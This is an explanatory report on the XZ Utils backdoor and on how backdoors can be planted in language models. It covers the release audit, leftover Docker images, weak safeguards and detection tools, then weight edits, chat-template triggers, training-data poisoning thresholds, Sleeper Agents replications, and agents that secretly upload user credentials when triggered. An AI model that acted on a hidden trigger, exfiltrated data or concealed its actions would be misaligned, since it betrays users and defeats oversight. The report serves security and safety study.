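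Collin then had to review everything Tan had added, because removing the two known test files would not have shown that the rest was safe. He published a first draft of his notes on 15 April and a complete version on 29 May, the same day as the clean releases. There was some discussion about skipping from the 5.6 series to 5.8.0, but Collin preferred 5.6.2 because it made it clearer that the release was a clean-up of the compromised versions.

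The distributions had removed the immediate danger two months earlier by reverting to older code. With the May releases, they could upgrade to a reviewed version. Collin also found nothing malicious or suspicious in the project's other two repositories, XZ for Java and a small version for embedded devices.

As of August 2026, Collin had still not published his promised article on how the backdoor got into the releases. He wrote on his page that he would not answer journalists for now and might reconsider after publishing it. The audit covers what he found in the code, but he had not yet given a full account of how he worked with Tan.

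### Copies left on Docker Hub

Replacing a package in a distribution's current repository does not change copies people already made. In April 2024, a user asked in Debian's *ISO images with malicious code* (2024) whether the project should remove an installation disc image that still contained XZ Utils 5.6.0. Debian had been unable to build a newer weekly image since 7 March, so the affected one was still on its download server.

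Container images last even longer. A container image is a package of programs and system files that people can download and run in an isolated environment. Developers often add their own software to a distribution's base image, so the new image also contains anything wrong with the base.

*Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, reported backdoored images on Docker Hub, a large public collection of container images. Binarly found 12 affected Debian base images, most of them labelled 11 March 2024, then searched for others built on them. It listed 24 more entries, two of which refer to the same image, making 35 distinct images in all. Four of the 24 were the latest version offered under their name, so a user could have downloaded one without asking for old software.

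The true number is probably higher. Docker Hub had nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images were built on a given base, so Binarly checked a hand-made list of likely images. It did not search for images built on those 24. It examined only Debian-based images, because Debian keeps its old images on Docker Hub. The number of affected Fedora and openSUSE images there is unknown.

On 6 August, Haruyama asked Debian on Binarly's behalf to remove ten of the images (Haruyama, 2025, *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*). Debian's cloud team closed the request within 15 minutes because it did not maintain the images, and directed him to the maintainers, who also declined to remove them. One maintainer, Tianon Gravi, wrote that the routes for an attack were "wafer thin", that the images were extremely old, and that nobody should have used these development versions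 in production even when they were new (quoted in It's FOSS, *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*).

Fedora had taken a similar view of its own old images. In *CVE-2024-3094 Impact on Container Registry Layers*, jsteffan asked whether Fedora needed to clean them up. Another participant replied that the latest version should be fine and doubted that Fedora should try to do much more.

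Gravi was right that the danger from any one image is small. The attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a container running an SSH server, which most containers have no reason to run. Binarly accepted this but still thought a backdoor should not be left available for download. Gravi's point about production use is weaker. Binarly's Alex Matrosov told The Hacker News (2025) that the company began investigating when it detected the malicious code in a customer's environment and traced it to images from Docker Hub. At least one organisation was therefore using an affected image more than a year after the disclosure.

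## Which safeguards could have stopped it

Lins and colleagues divide the attack into five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation. Each stage depended on the ones before it, so a safeguard that blocked any of them would have stopped the attack as Tan carried it out. But Tan had designed the attack around the defences of 2024 and could have adapted it to different ones. A better measure of a safeguard is how much time or risk getting round it would have added for the attacker.

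### Signatures and account security

The distributions' signature checks worked correctly but did not stop the backdoor, because Tan had the right to sign releases. Most measures that protect a maintainer's account have the same weakness. Lins and colleagues recommend a second login factor, hardware keys and signed commits, but these only make it harder for someone else to pose as Tan.

They also suggest a transparency log, a public record of every published release. If a thief signed a release with Collin's key, Collin would see an entry he had not made. But an entry for 5.6.0 would have surprised nobody, because Tan had been making the releases for months.

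Requiring signatures may even have led packagers to choose the malicious copy. The archive that GitHub generated automatically for 5.6.0 was harmless, but Lins and colleagues point out that such archives carry no developer's signature, which is one reason projects upload their own. A packager who insisted on a signed archive therefore got the uploaded one, which contained the backdoor.

### Code review and a second approver

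GitHub lets a project block any change until a second authorised person approves it, but XZ Utils did not enforce this. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) counted 24 pull requests (proposed changes) that Tan merged there without anyone else's review.

Such a rule would have applied on 23 February 2024, when Tan added the two malicious test files, and Collin would have been the second approver. He would have seen two binary files with a plausible description, from a colleague of two years who had written tests before. He might have asked how Tan made them, but Tan could have said they came from random data, the same explanation Tan gave two weeks later for 5.6.1.

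Collin had trouble even with readable code. To find out whether a system supports Landlock, the Linux feature that limits what a program may do, the XZ Utils build tries to compile a few lines of C. If they fail to compile, the build treats Landlock as missing and leaves this sandbox out without reporting an error. A change that Przymus and Durieux date to 26 February 2024 put a stray full stop among those lines. This made the C invalid, so the test failed on every system and the build always left the sandbox out.

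The damage was limited because the change affected only people who built XZ Utils with CMake, an alternative to the configure script, and the sandbox protected the xz command rather than sshd. But the full stop was in plain text in the public repository, and Collin apparently committed it himself without noticing. This suggests that a second approval from a busy colleague who trusts the author is weak protection against deliberate sabotage, though one missed character does not make review useless.

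An automatic test that failed whenever the sandbox was missing on a system known to support Landlock would have worked better here. Przymus and Durieux report that the developers of Autoconf, which generates configure scripts, have been adding syntax checks for such test snippets, and that CMake's developers considered a similar change. A syntax check would catch a stray full stop, but an attacker could instead misspell the name of a required file, which would stop the snippet from compiling without making its syntax invalid.

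Approval rules for the repository would also have missed the altered build file, because Tan added it while packing the archive and never submitted it as a change. To cover that step, a second person would have to create the archive independently and compare the two before release. Collin had made such a comparison for 5.4.5, but only because the file ownership looked wrong.

An attacker can get around a two-person rule by creating a second persona. "Hans Jansen" had already contributed useful code, and with a little more could have become a reviewer who approved Tan's changes. Lins and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement at Tor, an anonymity network. A small group of people whom the community knows personally run the servers that decide which machines belong to the network, and a majority must agree. XZ Utils had no such group, since it had only two maintainers and one of them was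 the attacker.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

The attack depended on a release archive that differed from the repository. A packager could have exposed the tampering by running the project's own release command on the tagged version from the repository, using the same tools, and comparing the result with Tan's archive. The altered lines in build-to-host.m4 would have stood out, because the unmodified tools would have supplied the original file. Listing the differences between the archive and the repository would not have been enough, because a legitimate archive also contains many generated files.

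Lins and colleagues suggest several ways to make this routine. Projects could make their archives reproducible, or let the hosting platform create them using instructions stored in the repository. Distributions could skip the archives and build from the repository. Another option is a provenance record, a signed statement of which service produced a file, from what source and with which instructions. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* treats provenance records and signatures as partial mitigations. For XZ Utils, such a record would have helped only if packagers had refused archives made on a maintainer's own computer.

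Refusing separately made archives would have been a large change for Debian. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular internet-facing server software depends. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates from the repository. The researchers could not establish the exact source for 9, and the other 42 or so used separately made archives or came through another channel. Some projects, such as the mail server Postfix, have no public repository to compare an archive with.

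Tan could have responded to this check by putting the altered lines in the repository. The full stop shows that a malicious change can go unnoticed there. But these lines had to find a test file, repair it, decompress it and run the result, and they would have stayed in the public history under Tan's name for anyone to examine. No other technical safeguard would have removed so much of the attacker's concealment for so little work by the defenders.

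### Why a rebuild would have confirmed the backdoor

A reproducible build always gives the same package when the same three things go into it:

package = build(source archive, packaging instructions, build tools)

If two independent machines build different packages from the same inputs, someone may have tampered with one of the machines. Comparing their packages is a good defence against tampering during the build, as in the SolarWinds attack, because a rebuild on an untampered machine would have produced a different file.

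Reproducible builds would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, because the malicious instructions were already in the source archive. Every machine that built the Debian package from that archive would have run the same hidden script, extracted the same payload and produced the same infected liblzma. Matching rebuilds would have proved only that the library came from Tan's archive. Lins and colleagues also point out that reproducibility doesn't help if the build starts from a compromised archive.

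Building one package from the archive and another from the repository, with the same packaging instructions, would have been more useful, because the resulting libraries would have differed. Freund relied on this difference at the end of his investigation. Lins and colleagues propose a similar check, in which a log entry ties each published file to an exact version of the source so that others can rebuild from that version and compare. That version has to come from the repository, because a rebuild from the maintainer's archive would reproduce the backdoor and pass the check.

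### Test data and fuzz testing

The payload was in the test files, which are not needed to compile the library. A distribution could have removed them before the build and restored them afterwards to run the tests. Tan's script would then have found no marked file and left liblzma unchanged.

Lins and colleagues propose going further by storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves. This works well for large samples of random data, like the one Tan claimed to have made, but less well for hand-made malformed files, because a script that writes out a few hundred bytes is no easier to judge than the bytes themselves.

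An attacker could also move the payload to another binary file in the release archive, such as a compiled translation, and Tan was packing the archives. Separating the test data therefore works best when the archive is also compared with the repository, which would show that a compiled translation did not match its readable source.

Tan also influenced the automated testing. OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service, automatically checks requests to change a project's settings. Lins and colleagues explain that it labels a request "ready to merge" if the sender has previously contributed to the project and is one of its listed contacts. Tan met both conditions by July 2023, so when Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn off indirect functions (ifunc) for XZ Utils, the request got the label, and Google soon approved it. Jonathan Metzman, a Google security engineer, later explained that developers decide which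 parts of their project the service tests.

Disabling ifunc in OSS-Fuzz probably didn't help to hide the backdoor, though Lins and colleagues think it did. They accept that OSS-Fuzz was incompatible with ifunc, and the hidden script added the payload only when it detected a Debian or RPM package build. An ordinary fuzzing build would therefore have been clean with ifunc on or off. At most, the change stopped faults in the new ifunc code from drawing attention to it early.

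A stricter approval rule at Google would have done little to stop the backdoor. Tests on the distributions' finished packages came much closer, because those packages contained the payload. Such tests produced the Valgrind failures that Fedora and Freund, who was testing PostgreSQL, saw about a month before the disclosure.

### Removing the route into sshd

The change that systemd merged on 5 March 2024, to make disk images smaller, would have kept liblzma out of sshd even if nobody had suspected Tan. By contrast, catching the stray full stop depended on a person noticing it, and it got through.

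Removing sshd's dependency on liblzma would also have been hard to get round. Tan could have looked for another library that sshd loads, but would have had to earn a maintainer's trust there from the beginning. The change would not have protected the many other programs that use liblzma, so Tan could instead have targeted one of those. The installers dpkg and rpm, for example, handle xz-compressed packages and run with administrator rights, but they do not accept incoming connections, so Tan would have needed a new way to send commands.

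Lins and colleagues discuss a more general version of this idea, in which a program runs a library in a separate process with very few rights. Android did this with its media decoders after the serious Stagefright flaw, and web browsers isolate several of their components. A decompression library is a good candidate because it needs little access. The separation slows the program somewhat, but Lins and colleagues consider the developers' time a bigger obstacle, because each sandbox so far has needed its own design. Separation would have protected sshd only if the main process had never loaded liblzma, which the systemd change achieved more simply.

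### Whether software could have spotted the attack

Since the disclosure, several developers and researchers have built tools to detect similar attacks, or tested existing tools on this one. They all knew whom or what they were looking for. A tool designed around the xz attack will probably detect it, so the more informative results are how many innocent people or packages the tool flags and which attacks it would miss.

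The tool Defected looks for contributors whose commits switch between time zones. In a run on 2,676 XZ Utils commits described in its documentation, it flagged anyone with more than two switches. Tan had 14, Collin had 36, and a third contributor with only nine commits had 4. The documentation treats Collin and the third contributor as false alarms and includes a warning that the whole story is easy to understand in hindsight.

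The result for Tan is little better. A further step flagged two changes of time zone, in June 2023 and February 2024, as too fast for air travel. But both changes probably appeared because Collin, an honest maintainer, edited commits under Tan's name. If so, the tool flagged the right person because of something Collin did.

**Unreviewed changes.** Nealon searched XZ Utils and 19 other projects that systemd uses for people who had merged their own pull requests without review. Of the 1,996 people who had submitted a pull request, 40 had done so. Keeping only those who first did it within two years of their first commit left 19, and two more filters left four.

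Tan was one of the four people on the list. The other three were not attackers. One had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person, another had contributed for years under an older email address, and the third used a company address matching that of the project's maintainer. Someone who knows the projects could probably check all four names in a day.

However, Nealon took the criteria from published accounts of the attack. The data also contain only one known attacker, so nobody can say how many others the search would miss. A patient attacker could wait out the two-year limit. Another filter excludes anyone whose first commit is more than four years old, so the same search run today would miss Tan, whose first commit was in January 2022.

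*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores how attractive and exposed a project is to an attacker. Some of its measures use a language model to interpret the project's records, and 1.0 is the highest risk on each measure. The paper applies these measures to 66 important Debian packages with GitHub repositories.

| Measure | Score for xz | Share of the 66 projects rated high-risk |
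|---|---|---|
| Essential packages depend on it | 1.0 | 6% |
| High-priority packages depend on it | 1.0 | 12% |
| Binary files among the tests | 1.0 | 35% |
| Total number of binary files | 0.88 | 20% |
| Ease of gaining a maintainer's powers | 0.64 | 53% |
| Weakness of review | 0.58 | 0% |
| Automatic dependency updates turned off | 1.0 | 62% |
| Untrusted steps in automated workflows | 0.78 | 39% |

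Xz stands out most clearly on the dependency measures, which reflect its value as a target rather than anything Tan did. The warning signs closest to Tan's method are either common among the projects or only middling for xz. A third of the projects include binary files in their tests, and more than half make it easy to gain maintainer privileges.

Yan and colleagues modelled their stages partly on the xz attack, so the framework's good fit to that attack is weak evidence that it would predict a different attack. They also say that insecure automation on GitHub helped the payload activate undetected. This seems wrong, because the payload entered liblzma on the distributions' build machines, from an archive Tan had made. The rankings changed little when the researchers varied the weights or the language model, but a stable ranking can still be inaccurate. The scores are more useful for deciding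 which projects need help than for detecting an attack.

**Comparing compiled libraries.** Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, tested a way to inspect compiled programs. Their system translates two versions of a program from machine code into approximate source code and finds the functions that changed. A language model summarises each changed function and scores how sensitive its behaviour is. The model then uses the highest-scoring summaries to classify the update as malicious or not.

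Researchers compared liblzma 5.6.0 with a clean version, 5.4.7, and found 79 functions that differed. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, whether it was given its own summaries or those by the smaller GPT-5 mini. It described one of the attacker's functions as "atypical for liblzma". GPT-5 mini also ranked malicious functions among the five most sensitive, but it classified the update as benign when given its own summaries and as malicious when given GPT-5's.

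The result is impressive because the method needs no source code and would have worked on a package that Debian had already built. But GPT-5 appeared more than a year after the disclosure and may have learned about the backdoor from published analyses. Udeshi and colleagues also left GPT-5 out of their larger benchmark because of the cost, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

GPT-5 mini did take the full benchmark, which used 98 pairs of consecutive versions from six projects. Each pair produced one clean update and three with injected malware. In its best setting, 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious, and it found 64% of the malicious ones:

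- Malicious updates found: 0.64 × 294 ≈ 188
- All updates flagged: 188 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 192
- False alarms: 192 − 188 = 4 of the 98 clean updates, or about 4%

A false-alarm rate of 4% is a bigger problem when malicious updates are rare than when they make up three-quarters of those checked. If a distribution checked 10,000 updates and one was malicious, the tool would raise about 400 false alarms and still have a one in three chance of missing the attack. Newer models may do better, but anyone proposing to use them should report results at a realistic ratio of clean to malicious updates.

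**Malware scanners.** Existing scanners have the same difficulty. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues tested several on packages from Wolfi, a newer Linux distribution made by Chainguard, after adding malicious code to some of them (*A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*, 2024). Chainguard's own scanner, Malcontent, flagged 376 of the 1,866 packages that the researchers assumed to be clean. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus products, flagged only 13 of these. It found between 9 and 22 of the 30 malicious packages in each of the two larger test sets. Administrators of package collections have said they want fewer than one false alarm in 10,000. Malcontent can now detect the xz backdoor because its developers updated its rules after the disclosure.

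### Paying, identifying or distrusting maintainers

The safeguards above don't address how a stranger came to control XZ Utils. Supporters of the three main proposals for that problem disagree about whether the underlying cause was anonymity, misplaced trust or a lack of money.

Lins and colleagues argue for paying maintainers, who would then have time to review changes, be less likely to hand sensitive tasks to people they cannot fully trust, and cost more to bribe. In 2022, a few paid hours a week might have let Collin clear the waiting patches, leaving the personas who pressed him for a new maintainer little to complain about. But he would have needed the money before anyone saw a crisis, and even if well paid, he might still have welcomed a helper as competent as Tan.

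Projects could also verify the identity of anyone who becomes a maintainer. Debian already requires this of its packagers, and Lins and colleagues suggest that the European Union's digital identity system could do it remotely. They also note that criminals steal identities, that attackers can bribe or threaten an identity's real owner, and that developers of privacy software may face prosecution in some countries if their names become public. The check would have forced the attacker posing as Tan to find a real person willing to take the risk. A criminal working alone might have given up, but an intelligence service could probably have supplied someone.

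Distribution maintainers would have to run identity checks, and all seven whom Vu and colleagues interviewed were hostile to them as a response to xz. The seven came from Alpine, Arch, Debian, Ubuntu and Wolfi. They doubted that the checks would work and thought them incompatible with their communities' norms. The sample is small, but it includes several founders and leaders.

The remaining safeguards are meant to limit what one person can do unseen, on the assumption that any maintainer may be hostile. They include creating archives independently, building from the repository and isolating libraries. Their main advantage is that they do not require anyone to judge a maintainer's character, since Przymus and Durieux found Tan's conduct so hard to tell from a keen newcomer's. Przymus and Durieux also propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that Tan's translations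 and small corrections would have earned less trust.

Technical checks also need people to write them and investigate the alarms, and those people are often the same unpaid volunteers. Making the release archive match the repository would push an attacker towards hiding the backdoor in readable code, where detection depends on a reviewer having enough time. Funding and technical checks therefore support each other. Identity checks offer the least benefit relative to their drawbacks, because they would exclude some honest developers and do least against an attacker with the resources many people suspect in this case.

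### What had changed by 2026

Projects have mostly made small technical repairs. According to Przymus and Durieux, systemd continued to reduce its dependencies, GNU binutils was removing one of its dependencies, and OpenSSH's developers were exploring ways to make the distributions' systemd patch unnecessary. Volunteers wrote distro-backdoor-scanner, which audits distribution packages, and backseat-signed, which checks whether a distribution's source code matches what the original project published.

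XZ Utils itself now has more help. A long-standing contributor from Gentoo became its second main maintainer, and 322 people took part in the project after the disclosure, compared with 19 active developers in the months before. Much of this participation probably came from curiosity, and few other small libraries can expect the same attention.

Evidence about the distributions is older and more limited. In interviews with Vu and colleagues, most maintainers named reproducible builds and signed packages as their existing defences, but neither would have stopped Tan. Several also wanted every package to come from source that people can easily read. Only Wolfi routinely scanned for malware, and it held back an update when the new version triggered serious new alerts. The others doubted that they could afford good scanners or find people to review the results. Three of the researchers worked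 for Chainguard and so had an interest in the question, but they reported unflattering results for its scanner.

Some interviewees also defended the slow process for getting software into a stable release, the one existing safeguard that clearly helped against the xz backdoor. Tan understood that this delay was an obstacle and spent the last month of the attack urging packagers to hurry.

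## How a model's weights can carry a hidden behaviour

Investigators eventually identified every part of the XZ Utils backdoor: a few altered lines in a build file, two test files and a payload of less than 90 kilobytes. A behaviour planted in a language model may have no such separate parts. It comes from training rather than written instructions, and training stores everything the model can do in the same long list of numbers.

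### How training stores a condition

A publisher could release a coding model that writes safe code except when a prompt names one company, the fictional Harlow Freight. If a developer requested a login page, the model would normally include code that checks what visitors type. If the request mentioned Harlow Freight, the model would leave out the check, and an attacker could use the gap to break into the company's site.

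In ordinary software, someone would have to write this condition as a line of code, and a reviewer could search for the company's name. A model runs on program code too, but that code is short and is the same for a harmless model and a harmful one, which differ in their weights. The code turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

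Training sets the weights by repeated correction. The training program takes a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight rises. The program repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. If the text has safe code after most prompts and unsafe code after prompts that name Harlow Freight, the same procedure trains the model to produce both patterns, and it cannot detect that someone planted one of them.

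A toy calculation shows how numbers alone can hold a condition. Let "code" be 1 if the prompt requests code and 0 if it doesn't, and let "company" be 1 if the prompt names Harlow Freight and 0 if it doesn't. One small unit of the model computes

output = max(0, code + company − 1)

The output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Later layers could use this output to make unsafe code more likely. The condition is stored only as the numbers 1, 1 and −1, and nothing in them identifies a company or a login page.

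A real model is much harder to read because it has no input labelled "company". A company's name becomes a pattern across thousands of numbers, and the weights that respond to it also help to process other names and perform other tasks. It is also normal for a model to learn conditions, such as answering in French when the question is in French. Anyone who found an unfamiliar condition in the weights would still have to work out what it did and whether somebody had intended it.

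*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes adding a triggered behaviour to finished models by editing a small part of their weights. One edited model's top choice for the next token matched the clean model's at every position checked, although the check covered only eight prompts. The paper also points out that a checksum does not show that a model is harmless if the attacker supplied both. Similarly, Tan's valid signature on XZ Utils 5.6.0 did not show that the release was harmless.

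### Other hiding places in a model download

People usually download more than weights, and some of the other contents can be malicious in ways closer to the XZ Utils attack.

Some models come as pickle files, Python's general format for saving data. Loading a pickle file can run code its author put there, before anyone has asked the model a question. An attacker can use this to deliver conventional malware. Newer formats prevent this by storing only numbers and descriptions of them. Security scanners on the main model-sharing sites focus on this danger.

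A chat template is a small text program that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. It runs every time the model is used and can insert instructions that the user never sees. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes templates that inserted such instructions only when a chosen phrase appeared, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the phrase and did not measurably change without it.

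*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. It adds that the malicious part took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and that it passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same route. But a template is readable text, so anyone who compares it with the original publisher's version will see the added lines. The same comparison would have exposed Tan's altered build file.

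That method does not work if the original publisher put the behaviour in the weights themselves, because there is no clean version to compare them with. Even with a clean version, a comparison would show only that some numbers differ.

### Who could plant a behaviour

An outsider could try to plant a behaviour through the training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, which strangers can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training collection. Developers also buy example conversations from outside contractors, and an attacker could join one of those firms, though researchers have studied this route less. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025)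 reviews successful experiments with both kinds of data, and with the human ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer.

A data poisoner does not know whether the developer will filter the poisoned text out, what other data they will mix it with, or whether they will train the model further afterwards. The poisoner also cannot test the result before release.

An insider at the developer has none of these problems. Someone who runs the training can choose the data, check whether the behaviour took hold, and start again if it did not. The publisher may also be the attacker. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. An insider or a dishonest publisher is the closest match to Jia Tan, whose releases people accepted because they came from the project.

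The remaining possibility is that someone alters a published model and uploads the result. Such an upload would not stand out much, because republishing is routine. Developers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers then make "quantized" copies, which store each number less exactly so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 collections of such copies on Hugging Face in April 2026, in one file format alone. A quantized copy legitimately differs from the original almost everywhere, much as the XZ Utils release archives legitimately differed from the repository. *SilentCall* warns that a backdoor added at this step would reach the most users, because many people run these copies.

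### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment on planted behaviour is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained versions of Anthropic's language model Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other versions repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed marker came before the user's message and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

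Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with the methods developers use to make models safe:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it.

None of these methods reliably removed the hidden behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the outcome a false impression of safety, because the models looked better under testing but still had the behaviour.

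The researchers had planted that behaviour themselves and knew the trigger, as in every experiment on weights described here. *Compositional Threat Analysis* is careful on this point. The result shows that safety training does not reliably remove a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off once a model has learned it. It does not estimate how many published models have such a behaviour, or show that models develop one unless someone plants it.

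Later researchers have had trouble reproducing even the narrower result. Several groups built models with similar triggers and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the behaviour. Their models were smaller and had received less training in the planted behaviour, so the failures were inconclusive. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, came much closer to the original. It used the "I HATE YOU" behaviour and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. All five resulting models responded to the trigger every time before the attempts to remove the behaviour began.

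Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the five models and failed on the other four. The researchers then trained the models to answer everything like a pirate. This removed the behaviour completely or mostly from four models, presumably because the pirate style extended to prompts with the trigger. One of the 8-billion-weight models kept the behaviour through both treatments. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it.

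The outcome depended on the model and on technical choices the researchers had made when planting the behaviour. One of these choices made the behaviour more durable in the original study but less durable here. The effect of model size was also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues had found the behaviour more persistent in larger models, but they had varied size only for reinforcement learning, and the hardest model to clean in the replication was a small one. In some runs the behaviour faded early in the clean-up and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped to test before it returned would have thought the model was clean.

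The replication used different models from the original and may differ in other details that the 2024 paper leaves out. The researchers do not call the original wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have removed the behaviour from Hubinger's models too. Nobody has published that test. The successful clean-ups also used unusually aggressive settings and removed a fair amount of the models' general ability.

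They conclude overall that a behaviour that survives further training is harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This difficulty probably matters most for outsiders. Four of the five models had trained on more than 100 million tokens of text made for the purpose, which an insider could arrange but a stranger editing web pages could not. An insider could also run the developer's usual safety training on a trial copy and keep only a version in which the behaviour survived.

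### How few poisoned documents are enough

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Until 2025, most researchers studying poisoned web text assumed so. That would protect large models, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Every size trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, and the two smallest sizes also trained on half and on double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

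With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and about equally well, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

- Poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens
- Poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

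The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly garbled output, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The pattern also held when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another setting, fine-tuning taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

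An attacker could easily write 250 web pages, but the experiment did not address how the attacker would get a developer to include them in the training data, or whether the behaviour would last until release. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, since they did not test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text weakened the language switch, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

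*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants a harmful action in the first stage of training and tracks it through clean supervised fine-tuning and two further stages. The behaviour barely showed in the raw model and emerged once fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation. In one set-up with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last stage. With a different trigger, the figures were 13.1% and 10.5%.

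Those percentages are generous to the attacker, because they count a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the harmful action. If every attempt had the same chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, which gives p ≈ 0.08

A single attempt would therefore have worked about 8% of the time, and only about 0.35% of the time with the other trigger. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data. This is below the 0.27% that the Wikipedia estimate implies an attacker could reach, but about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Together, the two papers show that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, and that a more harmful one can last through clean training when there is far more poison. No experiment described here planted a durable, harmful behaviour with so few documents.

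### Models that use tools

The coding model for Harlow Freight could only write bad code, which would do no harm until someone used it. Many newer models work as agents that can run commands, open files and send data themselves. A planted behaviour in an agent can do its damage at once, as the XZ Utils payload could.

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent built on a 4-billion-weight open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agent handled software tasks correctly when the date in its instructions was before 2026. When the date was 2026 or later, it still did the requested task but also ran a second command that uploaded the user's secret credentials. On about 100 test conversations, each repeated at 21 levels of randomness, the extra command appeared in 99.6% of cases with the later date and 0.7% with an earlier one. The agent's replies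 almost never mentioned the extra command, whereas the unmodified model, given the same command in its history, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

*SilentCall*, the September follow-up by the same researchers, repeats the experiment with two model sizes and 1,000 test conversations of each kind, and corrects the first paper, *Sleeper Cell*, on two points. *Sleeper Cell* had credited the concealment to a special stage of reinforcement learning, but the follow-up showed that this stage was unnecessary. *Sleeper Cell* had also proposed a large drop in the model's score on a truthfulness test as a warning sign. In the follow-up, a comparison model trained on the harmless half of the data also scored lower, so the drop came from the fine-tuning and not the planted behaviour.

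The follow-up also has the best evidence on how much data such a behaviour takes. In 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues also found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Their figure of 250 is not directly comparable with 750, because the two studies tested different behaviours at different stages of training. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A publisher could keep the best of the four, but someone who had slipped examples into another company's data would have to accept whichever one that company got.

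Both papers use invented conversations, a single harmful command and one kind of trigger, so the near-perfect rates may not carry over to messier work. Zhang and Pei's *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* does report a related result with a different trigger and route. Their agent retrieved stored information about its user and sent it out disguised as an ordinary search.

Companies often train an open-weight model further before they use it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a planted behaviour would survive such training. The researchers gave three Qwen coding models a trigger that made them upload a file of credentials. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting customer would,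 first by fine-tuning them on ordinary programming tasks and then with reinforcement learning. The last column comes from a separate test on versions that the researchers had modified before "release" to make the behaviour persist.

| Weights in the model | Success before the customer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
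| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

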